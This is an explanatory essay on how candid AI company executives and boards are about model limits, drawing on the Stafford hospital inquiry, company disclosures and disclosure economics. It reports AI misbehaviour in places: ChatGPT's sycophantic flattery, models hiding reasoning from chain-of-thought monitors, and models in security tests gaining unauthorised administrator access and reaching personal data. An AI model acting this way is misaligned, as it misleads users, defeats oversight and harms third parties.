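# Transparency and candour among the executives and board members of AI companies

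## What candour means for those who run AI companies

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known. Most knowledge about how their systems behave, and how well the methods for controlling them work, starts as private test results, incident reports and the opinions of the people who ran the tests. Executives decide how much of this to share, and with whom. Boards of directors supervise the executives but learn about the models mainly from them. Governments, investors and the public have even less access. The debate about candour in AI concerns how open executives and directors should be about what their systems and safety methods cannot do, what they are unsure of, and where they disagree with one another.

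### Honesty, transparency and candour

Honesty, in the narrow sense, means not lying. A chief executive can meet that standard for years by saying very little. The philosopher James Edwin Mahon writes in *Secrets vs. Lies* that most people think keeping secrets is generally permissible and lying is generally wrong, with exceptions to both. *P. Aarne Vesilind's Commentary on "Confidentiality Concerns"* states, "Not volunteering information is not lying, and it is not deception." The commentary uses a small example, in which one person has heard something about another's exam. Denying it when asked would be a lie, but keeping quiet would not.

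But Vesilind adds that withholding information deceives only if the listener had some reason to expect it to be shared. A chief executive owes the directors more news about the company than acquaintances owe each other about exams, so a silence that would be innocent between acquaintances can deceive a board.

Candour requires more than honesty. It means volunteering what listeners need in order to judge, including unwelcome information. Transparency means making information available to outsiders, whether or not anyone explains it frankly. A developer can be transparent without being very candid, for example by publishing a very long technical document with the damaging result buried deep inside it. An executive who tells the directors in a closed meeting that a safety test has stopped working is being candid but not transparent, since outsiders don't learn of it.

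Medicine has worked out these distinctions more carefully than the technology industry has. Robert Francis's public inquiry (2013) into failures of care at an English hospital trust in Stafford defined each term in its chapter *Openness, transparency and candour*. Openness meant proactively providing information about performance, "negative as well as positive". Transparency meant giving interested people the means to see what they need. Candour meant volunteering all relevant information to people whom the service had harmed or might have harmed, whether or not they had asked or complained. Candour from AI companies has to reach more people, because most of those with a stake have not been harmed so far and are trying to judge whether they will be.

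An organisation can fall badly short of candour without telling a lie, as one of Francis's cases shows. A junior doctor discharged a man who had ruptured his spleen in a cycling accident, and the man died the next day. In a report meant for the coroner, a consultant wrote that proper assessment might have prevented the death. The trust's solicitor asked the consultant to remove that passage. The trust then sent the coroner the junior doctor's statement but neither version of the consultant's report. Francis accepted that the law did not require the trust to volunteer the report and that the lawyers had acted in good faith, but still called the decision a serious error of judgement. Publishing the favourable part of what one knows and staying silent on the rest is usually called selective disclosure.

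### Limitations, uncertainties and disagreements

Executives show candour most plainly when they disclose a limitation, such as a safety test that no longer works well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did this in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026). He writes that OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its models behave well has been to read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out on its way to an answer. The method depends on the company not training that reasoning directly, because a model that is never rewarded for presentable reasoning has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and the company does have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their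 own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. Publishing this unwelcome fact about the company's main tool on its own website counts as candour, but Pachocki gives no measurements, so readers can't tell how large the decline is.

Uncertainties are different, because the speaker has no settled fact to disclose. The standard example is an estimate of the chance of disaster. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) adds that the figure covers ten years and assumes a lack of proper safeguards, and that Hubinger called current risks low. A listener needs those qualifiers as much as the number. Pachocki, OpenAI's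 chief scientist, offered no number. He wrote that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how trained behaviour carries over to new situations, and called for "extreme caution". A number commits the speaker more than a phrase like that does. Colleagues can say whether they share the estimate, and outsiders can ask whether the company's plans make sense at that level of risk. But nobody can check the estimate against the outcome in time for the answer to be useful.

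Candour also covers internal disagreement. If a chief executive releases a model against the safety team's advice, outsiders who see only the release will assume that everyone qualified to judge had agreed. In a milder case, OpenAI shipped an update in April 2025 that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) what had happened before the launch. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the favourable results and decided to launch, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

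The doubts came from testers who felt a vague unease, not from a safety team formally opposing the release, and OpenAI disclosed them only once the damage was public. It had not announced the update before launch. Still, outsiders learned from the admission that people inside the company had noticed a problem and that their judgement had carried too little weight in the decision. They could not have inferred this from the product.

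Executives can be open about any of these things without changing what their company trains, releases, spends on or lobbies for. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, points out that Pachocki's call for the industry to slow down appeared the same day OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, likewise describes leaders across the industry who grant that the technology could be catastrophic and go on making it more powerful. The warnings may be sincere. Pachocki says openly that OpenAI steers its research towards AI that improves itself, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

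### Four audiences

Executives answer to several groups, each of which can respond differently to bad news. Directors can dismiss the chief executive, and staff can resign or talk to a reporter. Governments can regulate the company, and the public can press them to do so. Investors can withhold their money or sue.

Leaders have reasons, not necessarily sinister ones, to be frank with one audience and evasive with another. If they tell safety researchers that a monitoring method is failing, the researchers can help fix it. If they tell investors during a funding round, the share price may fall. If they tell the public, competitors and anyone hoping to evade the monitor will also find out. Some of this unevenness is defensible. An outside auditor should see exactly how a safeguard fails, but those details don't belong on a public website.

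What someone tells one audience may also reach others. In the Stafford case, the solicitor thought the consultant's criticism suitable for a negligence claim but objected to sending it to the coroner, partly because such reports are read aloud at inquests with the press and the family present. Similarly, an executive writing to all staff at a company whose messages often reach journalists will probably write something fit for publication. Leaks inform the public, but they can also make later internal messages less frank.

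Frankness in public does not guarantee frankness with the board. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spent much of 2023 discussing AI's dangers with heads of state (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*). That November, the board dismissed him for being "not consistently candid" with it.

Staff are an unusual audience because much of what the other audiences hear comes from them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who then wrote an open letter to the company's oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that employees could once disagree openly and that the company had encouraged them to draw on independent safety organisations. Since the dismissals, they say, former colleagues have been afraid to do either. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*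 (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says it fired the researchers for mishandling sensitive information. On either account, the dispute is partly about what information could be shared and with whom.

### Directors, executives and unusual owners

A board of directors appoints and can remove the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. Executives run the company from day to day, choosing what to train, when to release it and what to put in the board's papers. Most directors at a large company are outsiders with other jobs who do not test the models themselves, and few would be able to.

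*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a division of labour borrowed from older hazardous industries. A named "risk owner" manages each risk, the board oversees how senior managers make decisions about risk, and a separate audit function, shielded from peer pressure, can challenge those decisions. The audit function gives the board a source of information other than the managers it supervises. Campos and colleagues also found that no AI developer had explicitly stated how much risk it would tolerate, expressed as a probability and a severity. Without such a figure, a director who is told that a risk is "low" has no standard for judging that claim.

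The Stafford inquiry shows how a board that depends on executives for information can be badly misled without anyone intending it. In June 2007 the hospital's medical director and director of nursing told the board in a paper that an outside data firm had found death rates at the lower end of the national benchmark, and that the board could therefore be "reassured". Robert Francis, who chaired the inquiry, concluded that the firm had produced no such report and that none of the people who cited it could have read it. He attributed this to carelessness rather than dishonesty. A director of an AI company who accepts a summary of a safety evaluation without asking for the evaluation runs the same risk.

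Organisations have more established channels for reporting bad news about money than for other bad news. The former head of the regulator that approved the Stafford trust for greater independence told Francis that a responsible chief executive would have reported a major fraud to him at once. But when the health inspectorate formally demanded information about patient care days before the approval, the trust's chief executive did not tell the regulator.

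Several AI companies have added unusual layers of governance above or around the board. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and later placed a for-profit business under it, so in 2023 a nonprofit's board governed a company with billions of dollars of outside investment. Three of the four directors who remained after Altman's removal were not employees. Since 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose and whose directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit still controls it. Delaware, where most public benefit corporations register, requires them to report on their purpose at least every two years, but only to their stockholders. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company, elects a majority of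 its directors.

These arrangements change whom the directors answer to, but do little by themselves to make the directors better informed. A trustee who chooses directors is one step further from the test results than they are, and needs candour from both the directors and the executives.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Meta's AI researchers work inside Meta, and xAI is part of Elon Musk's group of companies. In each case, the board at the top also oversees other large businesses.

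### What the evidence can show, and about whom

Researchers use formal models to work out what a self-interested speaker would disclose under stated assumptions. These models are good at explaining cheap talk, a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot check, but they don't show whether a particular executive fits the assumptions. Field studies cover real hospitals and central banks that became more open, and their relevance depends on how closely an AI company resembles those institutions. Experiments can isolate how people react when someone admits doubt, though usually with low stakes and among strangers.

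Evidence from the companies is closer to the subject but harder to interpret. A public statement shows what someone said, but is weaker evidence of what they believed. Sworn testimony carries a penalty for lying, but lawyers choose the questions and witnesses answer them years later. Published documents include the system card, which a developer issues with a model to describe its tests, abilities and known faults, and the risk report, in which the developer explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. The company chooses what to include in both, though a third-party auditor, an outside body with access to check safety claims, can sometimes identify omissions.

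Employees know things that no document contains, but they also have grievances and loyalties. A whistleblower, an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to an authority, the board or the public, sees only part of the company. Other insiders may stay silent because they are content, or because they have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company. Francis found that even England's care regulator had used such clauses inappropriately. The law shows what people must disclose. For instance, a statutory duty of candour obliges an organisation to tell affected people when something has gone wrong, but field studies are needed to show whether organisations comply.

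Most of the evidence from inside the companies concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, and the fears reported there concern those two companies. A June 2024 letter, which Burga (2024) covered in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, is one of the few insider documents that discuss Google DeepMind. The most likely explanation is a mixture of chance and company culture. OpenAI's board fell out publicly with its chief executive, and lawsuits and leaks then exposed the kind of documents that other companies still keep private. OpenAI and Anthropic also employ many people who joined because they worried about safety and who discuss those worries in public. At Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, a dispute over a model can probably begin and end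 within a much larger organisation without outsiders hearing of it.

OpenAI itself published some of the most damaging material about the company, including an account of the sycophancy episode. Ranking companies by how many faults they admit would rate OpenAI worse than a rival that had made the same mistake and kept quiet. The scarcity of material on Meta or xAI is not evidence that their leaders are more or less candid than OpenAI's.

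## The arguments for openness, and how it differs from changing strategy

The case for candour rests on what other people could do with the information. A legislature could pass a law, a rival could agree to slow down, a director could block a release, and an engineer at the company could spot a mistake. They need different information, some of it shared publicly and some privately. They could all use it even if the company were still building AI.

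### Who could act on it

Few legislators can evaluate a frontier model themselves, so they watch how worried its builders seem. If the builders privately expect disaster but publicly talk about sensible safeguards, legislators will conclude that sensible safeguards are enough. Campaigners for a halt to AI development made this argument in 2023, after talking to many safety researchers, investors and politicians. They reported that too many of these people thought progress would ideally stop but won't, so it is better to ask for what is feasible and avoid sounding extreme. The campaigners called this lying because, by their definition, anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably leaves others with a false one has lied, whatever the motive.

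That definition is too broad. A man who takes iron tablets and never mentions them leaves his acquaintances with a false belief about his diet, but nobody would call him a liar. The campaigners' argument also needs the premise that these speakers owe these listeners the truth. Vesilind supplies it with the condition that silence deceives when the listener had reason to expect disclosure. An executive who testifies to a legislature about AI risk has given it that reason, while a junior engineer who has never spoken in public has not. The campaigners also assumed that the people who stayed quiet shared their view, but some replied that they disagreed because they thought well-designed regulation could greatly reduce the danger without an immediate halt.

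People who say only true things but choose them carefully are a harder case. Advocates of AI rules in Washington often talk about terrorists using AI to design a biological weapon. A grant evaluator who had interviewed a number of them came to believe that many worried more about AI systems seizing control, but led with biological weapons because officials took those more seriously. This is selective disclosure, even though the advocates also fear the weapons. Their reason was practical, since one clumsy meeting can turn a congressional office against a proposal for months, and they know those offices better than their critics do. But each time an adviser holds back an opinion, it sounds stranger when the next adviser voices it.

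Rivals need to know each other's terms to coordinate. Suppose several companies would each prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but none will slow down alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if all of them take part, and a hunter who doubts the others does better to go after a rabbit. It isn't enough for every hunter to be willing, because each has to know that the others are too. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month moratorium on frontier AI, and a magazine article a week later called for an indefinite one. When OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic appeared not to have answered either, a group of safety advocates publicly asked them to. The group suggested that a company could usefully say it would pause under certain circumstances, or if a named rival accepted certain conditions. They acknowledged that silence might sometimes help coordination,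 but asked any company that chose to stay silent to say so publicly.

Another appeal from 2023 asked the companies to explain why they were building artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that are generally smarter than people. In the proposed statement, a company would acknowledge that it was trying to build AGI, that this could cause human extinction, and that specific features of its situation led it to go ahead anyway. It would also list observations that outsiders could verify and that would make it strongly consider stopping. A more modest version asked only for a web page giving the leadership's estimate of the chance that AI kills more than a billion people, so that words like "catastrophe" in company documents would have a fixed meaning.

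The list of stopping conditions matters most for coordination and is the easiest part to fake. A company can name terms that it expects nobody to meet, or claim to be willing to stop in the hope that a rival will relax. Without some means of checking, others have little reason to believe the promise, so terms that an inspector could verify are much more useful than a general readiness to pause if others do. Some companies may not want to stop on any terms. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it did not think stopping AGI forever was possible or desirable, because the benefits were so large. This was also a frank answer, and governments could learn from it that they could not rely on the company's goodwill for a permanent halt.

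The argument for candour with boards is that directors can act only on what they know, and it doesn't depend on telling the public anything. Campos and colleagues' independent audit function would help, though not with things that nobody in the company can see. In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, picked out a warning that the company could lose visibility into its own operations, because its models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. A board that receives only test results would not learn of this loss of visibility unless the executives volunteered that the results cover less of the company's work than they used to.

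Finally, people can correct an error only if somebody discloses their doubts. Cryptographers rely on this idea when they publish a cipher and invite everyone to break it. DeepMind and OpenAI, by contrast, began around 2022 to restrict what staff could publish and post online, as they commercialised their work, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers for unflattering implications. The employee said that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, and that the process affected which projects people were willing to take on. The effect on projects may be the greater loss, since nobody can review research that people were afraid to start. This is one person's account, though, and a company has every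 right to check what goes out under its name.

### What people inside the companies answered

In 2025 two writers applied the argument to safety researchers employed by the companies. They wrote that many of these researchers think the race is unacceptably dangerous, would prefer a ban, and take the job to improve matters from within. The writers asked them to say so in public. They also wanted the companies to let staff speak without retaliation, and everyone else to admire the researchers who spoke and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who didn't. Their case was partly about coordination and partly about character. They expected researchers who stayed quiet to adjust little by little until they lost their original purpose in taking the job.

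The employees who replied disagreed with one another. An OpenAI researcher repeated publicly that racing to superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe seemed really bad, and that he wished the world could coordinate to avoid it. A colleague opposed any pause or ban but defended the researcher's right to speak. Another OpenAI employee felt good about speeding up the technology and thought the odds of disaster in the next few decades were tiny, but would still support a ban in advance on dangerous superintelligence. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable called the world's approach incredibly reckless, and reported saying so inside the company with little social consequence.

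A safety researcher at Google DeepMind gave the fullest reply. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic and saw no point in campaigning for one. He expected that a public statement from someone in his position would either go unnoticed or annoy the people whose decisions he hoped to influence. He would rather see researchers write a persuasive internal memo. He believes that employees at a large company get permission to give interviews on the understanding that they will not hand a journalist an embarrassing headline, and that communications departments often require a say in how a podcast is edited. He admitted that someone who took his own interviews as his full opinion might draw wrong conclusions. He thought audiences should assume that anyone representing a big company is holding something back.

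His opponents focused on that drawback, arguing that officials who hear only measured optimism from alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what their developers intend, will think the experts have the problem under control. One participant said that some politicians respond to talk of extinction risk by asking whether the experts actually want to stop. A former OpenAI employee recalled being vaguely afraid to speak publicly while working there, often for no concrete reason.

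The DeepMind researcher is probably right that a few more signatures would not produce a treaty. But the exchange showed outsiders, who could have imagined that safety staff were all content or all terrified, that opinions varied and why some people kept quiet, though neither side was aiming to show this. The participants were a self-selected group on a specialist website, so the exchange is not a sound basis for estimating what most employees think.

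### Being frank and changing course

Most of these appeals are for company leaders to speak openly, which is different from changing what the company does. A company can speak frankly about the danger and carry on as before, or change its strategy (what it trains, releases, spends on or lobbies for) without explaining the change to anybody. People easily confuse the two, and complain that a company which admits the danger and continues has not been honest.

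| | Carries on as before | Changes course |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | Anthropic admitted in January 2026 that a wiser civilization would probably develop AI differently, and went on developing it. | OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic ChatGPT update in 2025 and explained how it had underweighted its testers' doubts. |
| Not frank | OpenAI, on the former employee's account in Transformer, vetted research for unflattering implications while it pressed ahead commercially. | Invented example: a developer finds that a new model hides its reasoning from monitors, delays the launch by three months and blames a shortage of chips. |

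The hypothetical developer behaved well in one respect, because the delay made its users safer. But a rival training a similar model will not know to look for the same fault, and a regulator counting incidents will miss this one. Real cases like this probably exist but are hard to find, because outsiders see only a late product. Most of the argument is about companies that are frank but do not change their strategy.

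### A wiser civilization

On 22 January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution of more than 20,000 words (Rozenshtein, 2026, *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*), which it uses in training to shape the values and behaviour of its model Claude. Writing for the company in *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith say that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing advanced AI quite differently, with more caution, less commercial pressure and closer attention to whether AI systems have moral status, meaning interests that count for their own sake. They say Anthropic is betting that it is better to take part and try to shape the technology than to abstain. They concede that competition, lack of time and immature science constrain the company's efforts to do right, but add, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless." They also apologise if Claude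 has interests that the company is needlessly harming.

Few companies have written anything like this about their own main activity, and it includes much of the four-part statement that critics asked for in 2023. Near the beginning, Askell and Carlsmith call AI potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in human history. They explain the decision to go ahead as a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. They also grant that many good, wise and reasonable people disagree with the strategy. But where they explain the bet, they do not say what would show that it had failed, or what Anthropic would do then. A month later, as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts, the company removed the commitment to pause from its scaling policy, which sets its rules for developing stronger models.

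The admission also appears in an odd place. Askell and Carlsmith wrote the document primarily for Claude, and the sentence about a wiser civilization comes late, in a discussion of the model's wellbeing. Anyone can read it, so it is transparent, but candour towards a legislature would mean telling legislators the same thing in a hearing, without waiting for someone to find it.

A company can believe all this and carry on without contradiction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 2% if every developer slows down together, 10% if Anthropic stays in the race, and 12% if Anthropic leaves and the others continue. Someone who believed these figures could call the race reckless because it raises the risk from 2% to 10%, and stay in it because leaving would raise the risk to 12%.

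So a company can logically be frank without stopping. But evidence for one gap is not evidence for the other, and the sentence about a wiser civilization concerns the gap that few of the company's critics would dispute. They dispute whether the company's presence helps. A strong competitor pushes the others to move faster and hires able people who might have worked elsewhere, and its reputation for caution may make the whole industry look more responsible than it is. If those effects are large, the 12% might really be 8%, and the company should leave. Every developer can also believe that it is more careful than the others, which cannot be true of all of them.

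A company that sincerely held the beliefs in the example would also do some things differently while it stayed in the race. It would press governments for limits that bind every developer, because such limits would move the world towards the 2% without giving a rival an advantage. It would also publish its terms for a joint slowdown. Lobbying is part of strategy, so candour and strategy cannot be fully separated. A frank company need not stop, but it would have to explain any lobbying against workable limits on everyone. The 2025 appeal made a comparison with nuclear arms control, in which the United States stayed ready to build more warheads while making clear that it would accept a saner arrangement.

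### Empty words and excuses

Some critics call frankness without action empty. *How do you price the end of the world?*, from the news site Semafor, includes a mock risk warning for an AI company's share sale, in which management considers the collapse of civilization "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission". The satire works because the executives who gave warnings in 2026 were visibly still working on what they warned about.

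A warning can be accurate and useful even if the speaker doesn't act on it. If a chief executive tells a senate committee that the company's safety methods are failing, the committee can legislate whether or not the company slows down. Inaction does make the warning less credible, because listeners reasonably treat a speaker's conduct as evidence of what the speaker believes. One advocate of a halt said policy staff have a ready reason to dismiss such warnings, which is that the companies would act differently if they really believed them.

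The complaint that such admissions are self-excusing is harder to answer. If a company blames civilization, it blames something that nobody can sue or vote out. A company that blames competition for its lack of caution leaves out that it is part of the competition its rivals complain of. Belshaw doesn't think the constitution is bad, but worries in *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics* that good corporate documents take the place of democratic institutions, because thoughtful people at a company are still not accountable to those the technology affects. Rozenshtein notes that the document gives final authority to Anthropic's own "legitimate decision-making processes". The line about full responsibility suggests that the writers expected this complaint, but responsibility normally means that someone else can demand an account and impose a consequence.

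Critics can also quote the same admission against the company. The essay *What Even Is This Timeline* similarly argues that what anyone knows about alignment in 2026 falls absurdly short of what a mature civilization would require, and connects this to calls for an international ban on AI research. Someone arguing for a ban to a government can now cite a leading developer in support of that premise.

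### Alarm and dangerous details

Executives sometimes hold back for fear of frightening people. False alarms also use up attention. A safety researcher who had signed the 2023 letter later thought it premature, and worried that early calls for a pause would exhaust the political will that a later call might need. This is a reason to be careful about when to demand a halt, but a weaker reason to keep quiet about a test result or about what one would support if others agreed to it.

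A disclosure in December 2026 was a small test of the fear that openness will alarm the public. It also raised the separate problem of disclosing details that could help an attacker. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public, and they did not name any algorithm.

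Three days earlier, government agencies had referred to the findings without naming the companies that made them. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares the official descriptions. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and also breaks foreign ones, wrote of "a significant threat". In a joint statement, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two descriptions. On the day of the companies' announcement, the price of bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and lost the gain by mid-afternoon, although the companies had not disclosed whether the flaws affect the mathematics that bitcoin relies on.

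Many people were already confused. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson (2026) describes scary headlines about an earlier Anthropic result, which concerned a new generation of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had to explain that the new weaknesses had nothing to do with that earlier result. This is only one episode, but vague and inconsistent statements seem to have caused much of the confusion, and a fuller account might have calmed people down.

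A fuller account could also have helped attackers. The companies withheld their methods, restricted access to the findings and said openly that they were doing so. They still gave others enough to act on by urging everyone to move to the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. They also brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and promised stronger safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. The episode is therefore a case of frankness with a change of course, though a limited one. Neither company announced a halt to such research. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) for the view that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from finding the same things.

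Anthropic had shown in July that it would publish such work when the danger was lower. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The two decisions suggest a reasonable rule, which is that a company should publish the details when nobody is exposed. Otherwise, it should publish the existence of the problem and the remedy, and show the rest to someone competent outside the company.

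In December the companies also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, which is harder to defend. A date could conceivably help an attacker judge how hard the flaws are to find, but it would also let the public check the companies' claim to have reported them "promptly", which only the companies and the officials they briefed can do now.

### Money, liability and motive

Frankness might also send customers, investors and staff to a less careful rival. In a discussion of the 2023 appeals, one participant predicted that OpenAI would lose a great deal of business if it gave a 10% chance that its AI would kill a billion people while Meta dismissed such talk as fearmongering. Another pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already put the chance of human civilization ending at about 25%, without obvious damage.

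Events since then support the second participant. R&D World put Anthropic's annualised revenue at roughly $47 billion in late May 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, in an article that also covered a company post raising the idea of a pause. In October Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the share sale went ahead in November. But demand for AI was growing fast enough to hide the loss of many customers, and candour might harm a weaker company in a worse year. Candour can attract staff as well as drive them away. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, had joined earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety.

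Lawyers worry that a plaintiff will read an admission aloud in court. Silence is also a legal risk, at least with investors, because a company selling shares must disclose what could go wrong. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing and 38 in SpaceX's. But Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to anyone other than investors, and calls for a second kind of prospectus. So a company that lets fear of liability decide what it discloses will be franker with its shareholders than with the public.

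Finally, some people suspect that the warnings are marketing. A company that calls its product a threat to humanity also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and a company that gives such warnings more often than its rivals looks more responsible than they do. The State of AI argues that for five years existential risk was an "unusually cheap thing" for Anthropic to discuss, and that discussing it helped set the company's products apart. It adds that a prospectus is different because management is legally liable for the statements it makes there.

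A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false, and outsiders can rarely establish motives. They can ask whether a disclosure contains anything that a marketing department would have cut. General talk of extinction fails that test, but Anthropic passed it by disclosing in its prospectus that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, and then reached someone's personal information. OpenAI made a comparable admission in August 2026, when it reported that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models from inadvertently hacking Hugging Face, another AI company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The length of a risk section is much weaker evidence of candour, because lawyers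 have their own reasons to list every danger they can think of.

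## Formal models of when leaders disclose and when they stay silent

An executive deciding whether to publish a bad test result has to guess how customers, investors and officials would react to the result and to silence. Since the early 1980s economists have studied this kind of choice with small mathematical models, in which a speaker knows something relevant to a decision the listener must make. The economist looks for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which neither could do better by changing only their own conduct. The results depend heavily on whether the listener can check what the speaker says.

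### Silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Each box holds from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number, and the buyer can count the apples after the sale, so the seller does not lie. The seller can still be vague, by saying nothing or by saying "at least six" about a box of sixty.

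A buyer who thinks about the seller's motives won't be fooled. If the box held seven apples, the seller could have said "at least seven" and charged more, so "at least six" must mean exactly six. Silence must mean the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that a statement allows, the seller does best to give the true number.

Economists call this process unravelling. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose only those with at least 3.8 reveal their grades. Employers will assume the rest average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 now gains by disclosing. Once they do, the students still silent average 2.45, and those above 2.45 gain by disclosing too. This continues until every student except the weakest has a reason to disclose.

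Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data, and called the listener's attitude "extreme skepticism". He suggested that the model could also describe a regulated firm trying to persuade its regulator.

The argument is optimistic when applied to AI. Suppose everyone knows that a developer has tested whether its new system can help someone make a biological weapon. If the system card leaves out the result, readers should assume the worst. A developer with a mediocre result would therefore publish it so that readers don't think it was terrible. A law against lying would then be enough to reveal every result.

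But outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run. Milgrom pointed out that his result holds only if the buyer can verify both the data and a statement like "I have reported everything I know". Nobody can verify that about a frontier developer without seeing its records. A third-party auditor with access to the full list of tests could verify it, and confirming that the list is complete could help outsiders considerably even if the auditor published no results.

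Grossman also limited the argument to statements that a third party can check cheaply. A doctor can state how many malpractice suits he faces, but a claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague to check. A claim that an AI system is safe is closer to the second kind of statement than the first.

Even a complete set of checkable results can mislead if it is too long to read. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's results. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one reported. Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests, scored from 0 to 100, and reports only the best three scores, which are 96, 91 and 88. A naive reader sees an average of 92. A reader who also knows that there were ten tests will conclude that the other seven scored at most 88. If every score up to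 88 is equally likely, those seven should average 44, and all ten about 58.

### When there may be nothing to disclose

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. In his model, as Smith explains it, a manager may not have the information and can't prove that they lack it. Outsiders therefore can't tell a silent manager with bad news from one with no news, which lets managers conceal bad news.

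A simple example shows how much developers can hide. Suppose the quality of an AI system is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the developer has evidence of its quality with probability q. Let v be the value that outsiders place on the system if the developer says nothing. A developer with evidence will publish it if the quality is above v and stay silent if the quality is below v.

Silent developers are therefore a mixture. A share 1 − q of all developers have no evidence, and their systems average 0.5. A share qv have evidence of a quality below v, and their systems average v/2. Outsiders value silence at the average for the whole silent group:

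v = [(1 − q)/2 + qv²/2] / [(1 − q) + qv]

Multiplying out gives qv²/2 + (1 − q)v − (1 − q)/2 = 0. If q is 0.5, v is about 0.41, and if q is 0.8, v falls to about 0.31. A developer whose system scores 0.35 would therefore hide the result when q is 0.5 and publish it when q is 0.8. When q reaches 1, v falls to zero and every developer publishes its result, as in the apple example.

This is a good argument for requiring tests, as some laws now do. When tests are required, developers can less believably claim ignorance, so silence looks worse and more of them publish their results. This works only if outsiders know that the tests took place, because extra testing done in secret gives a developer more to hide without giving it more reason to publish.

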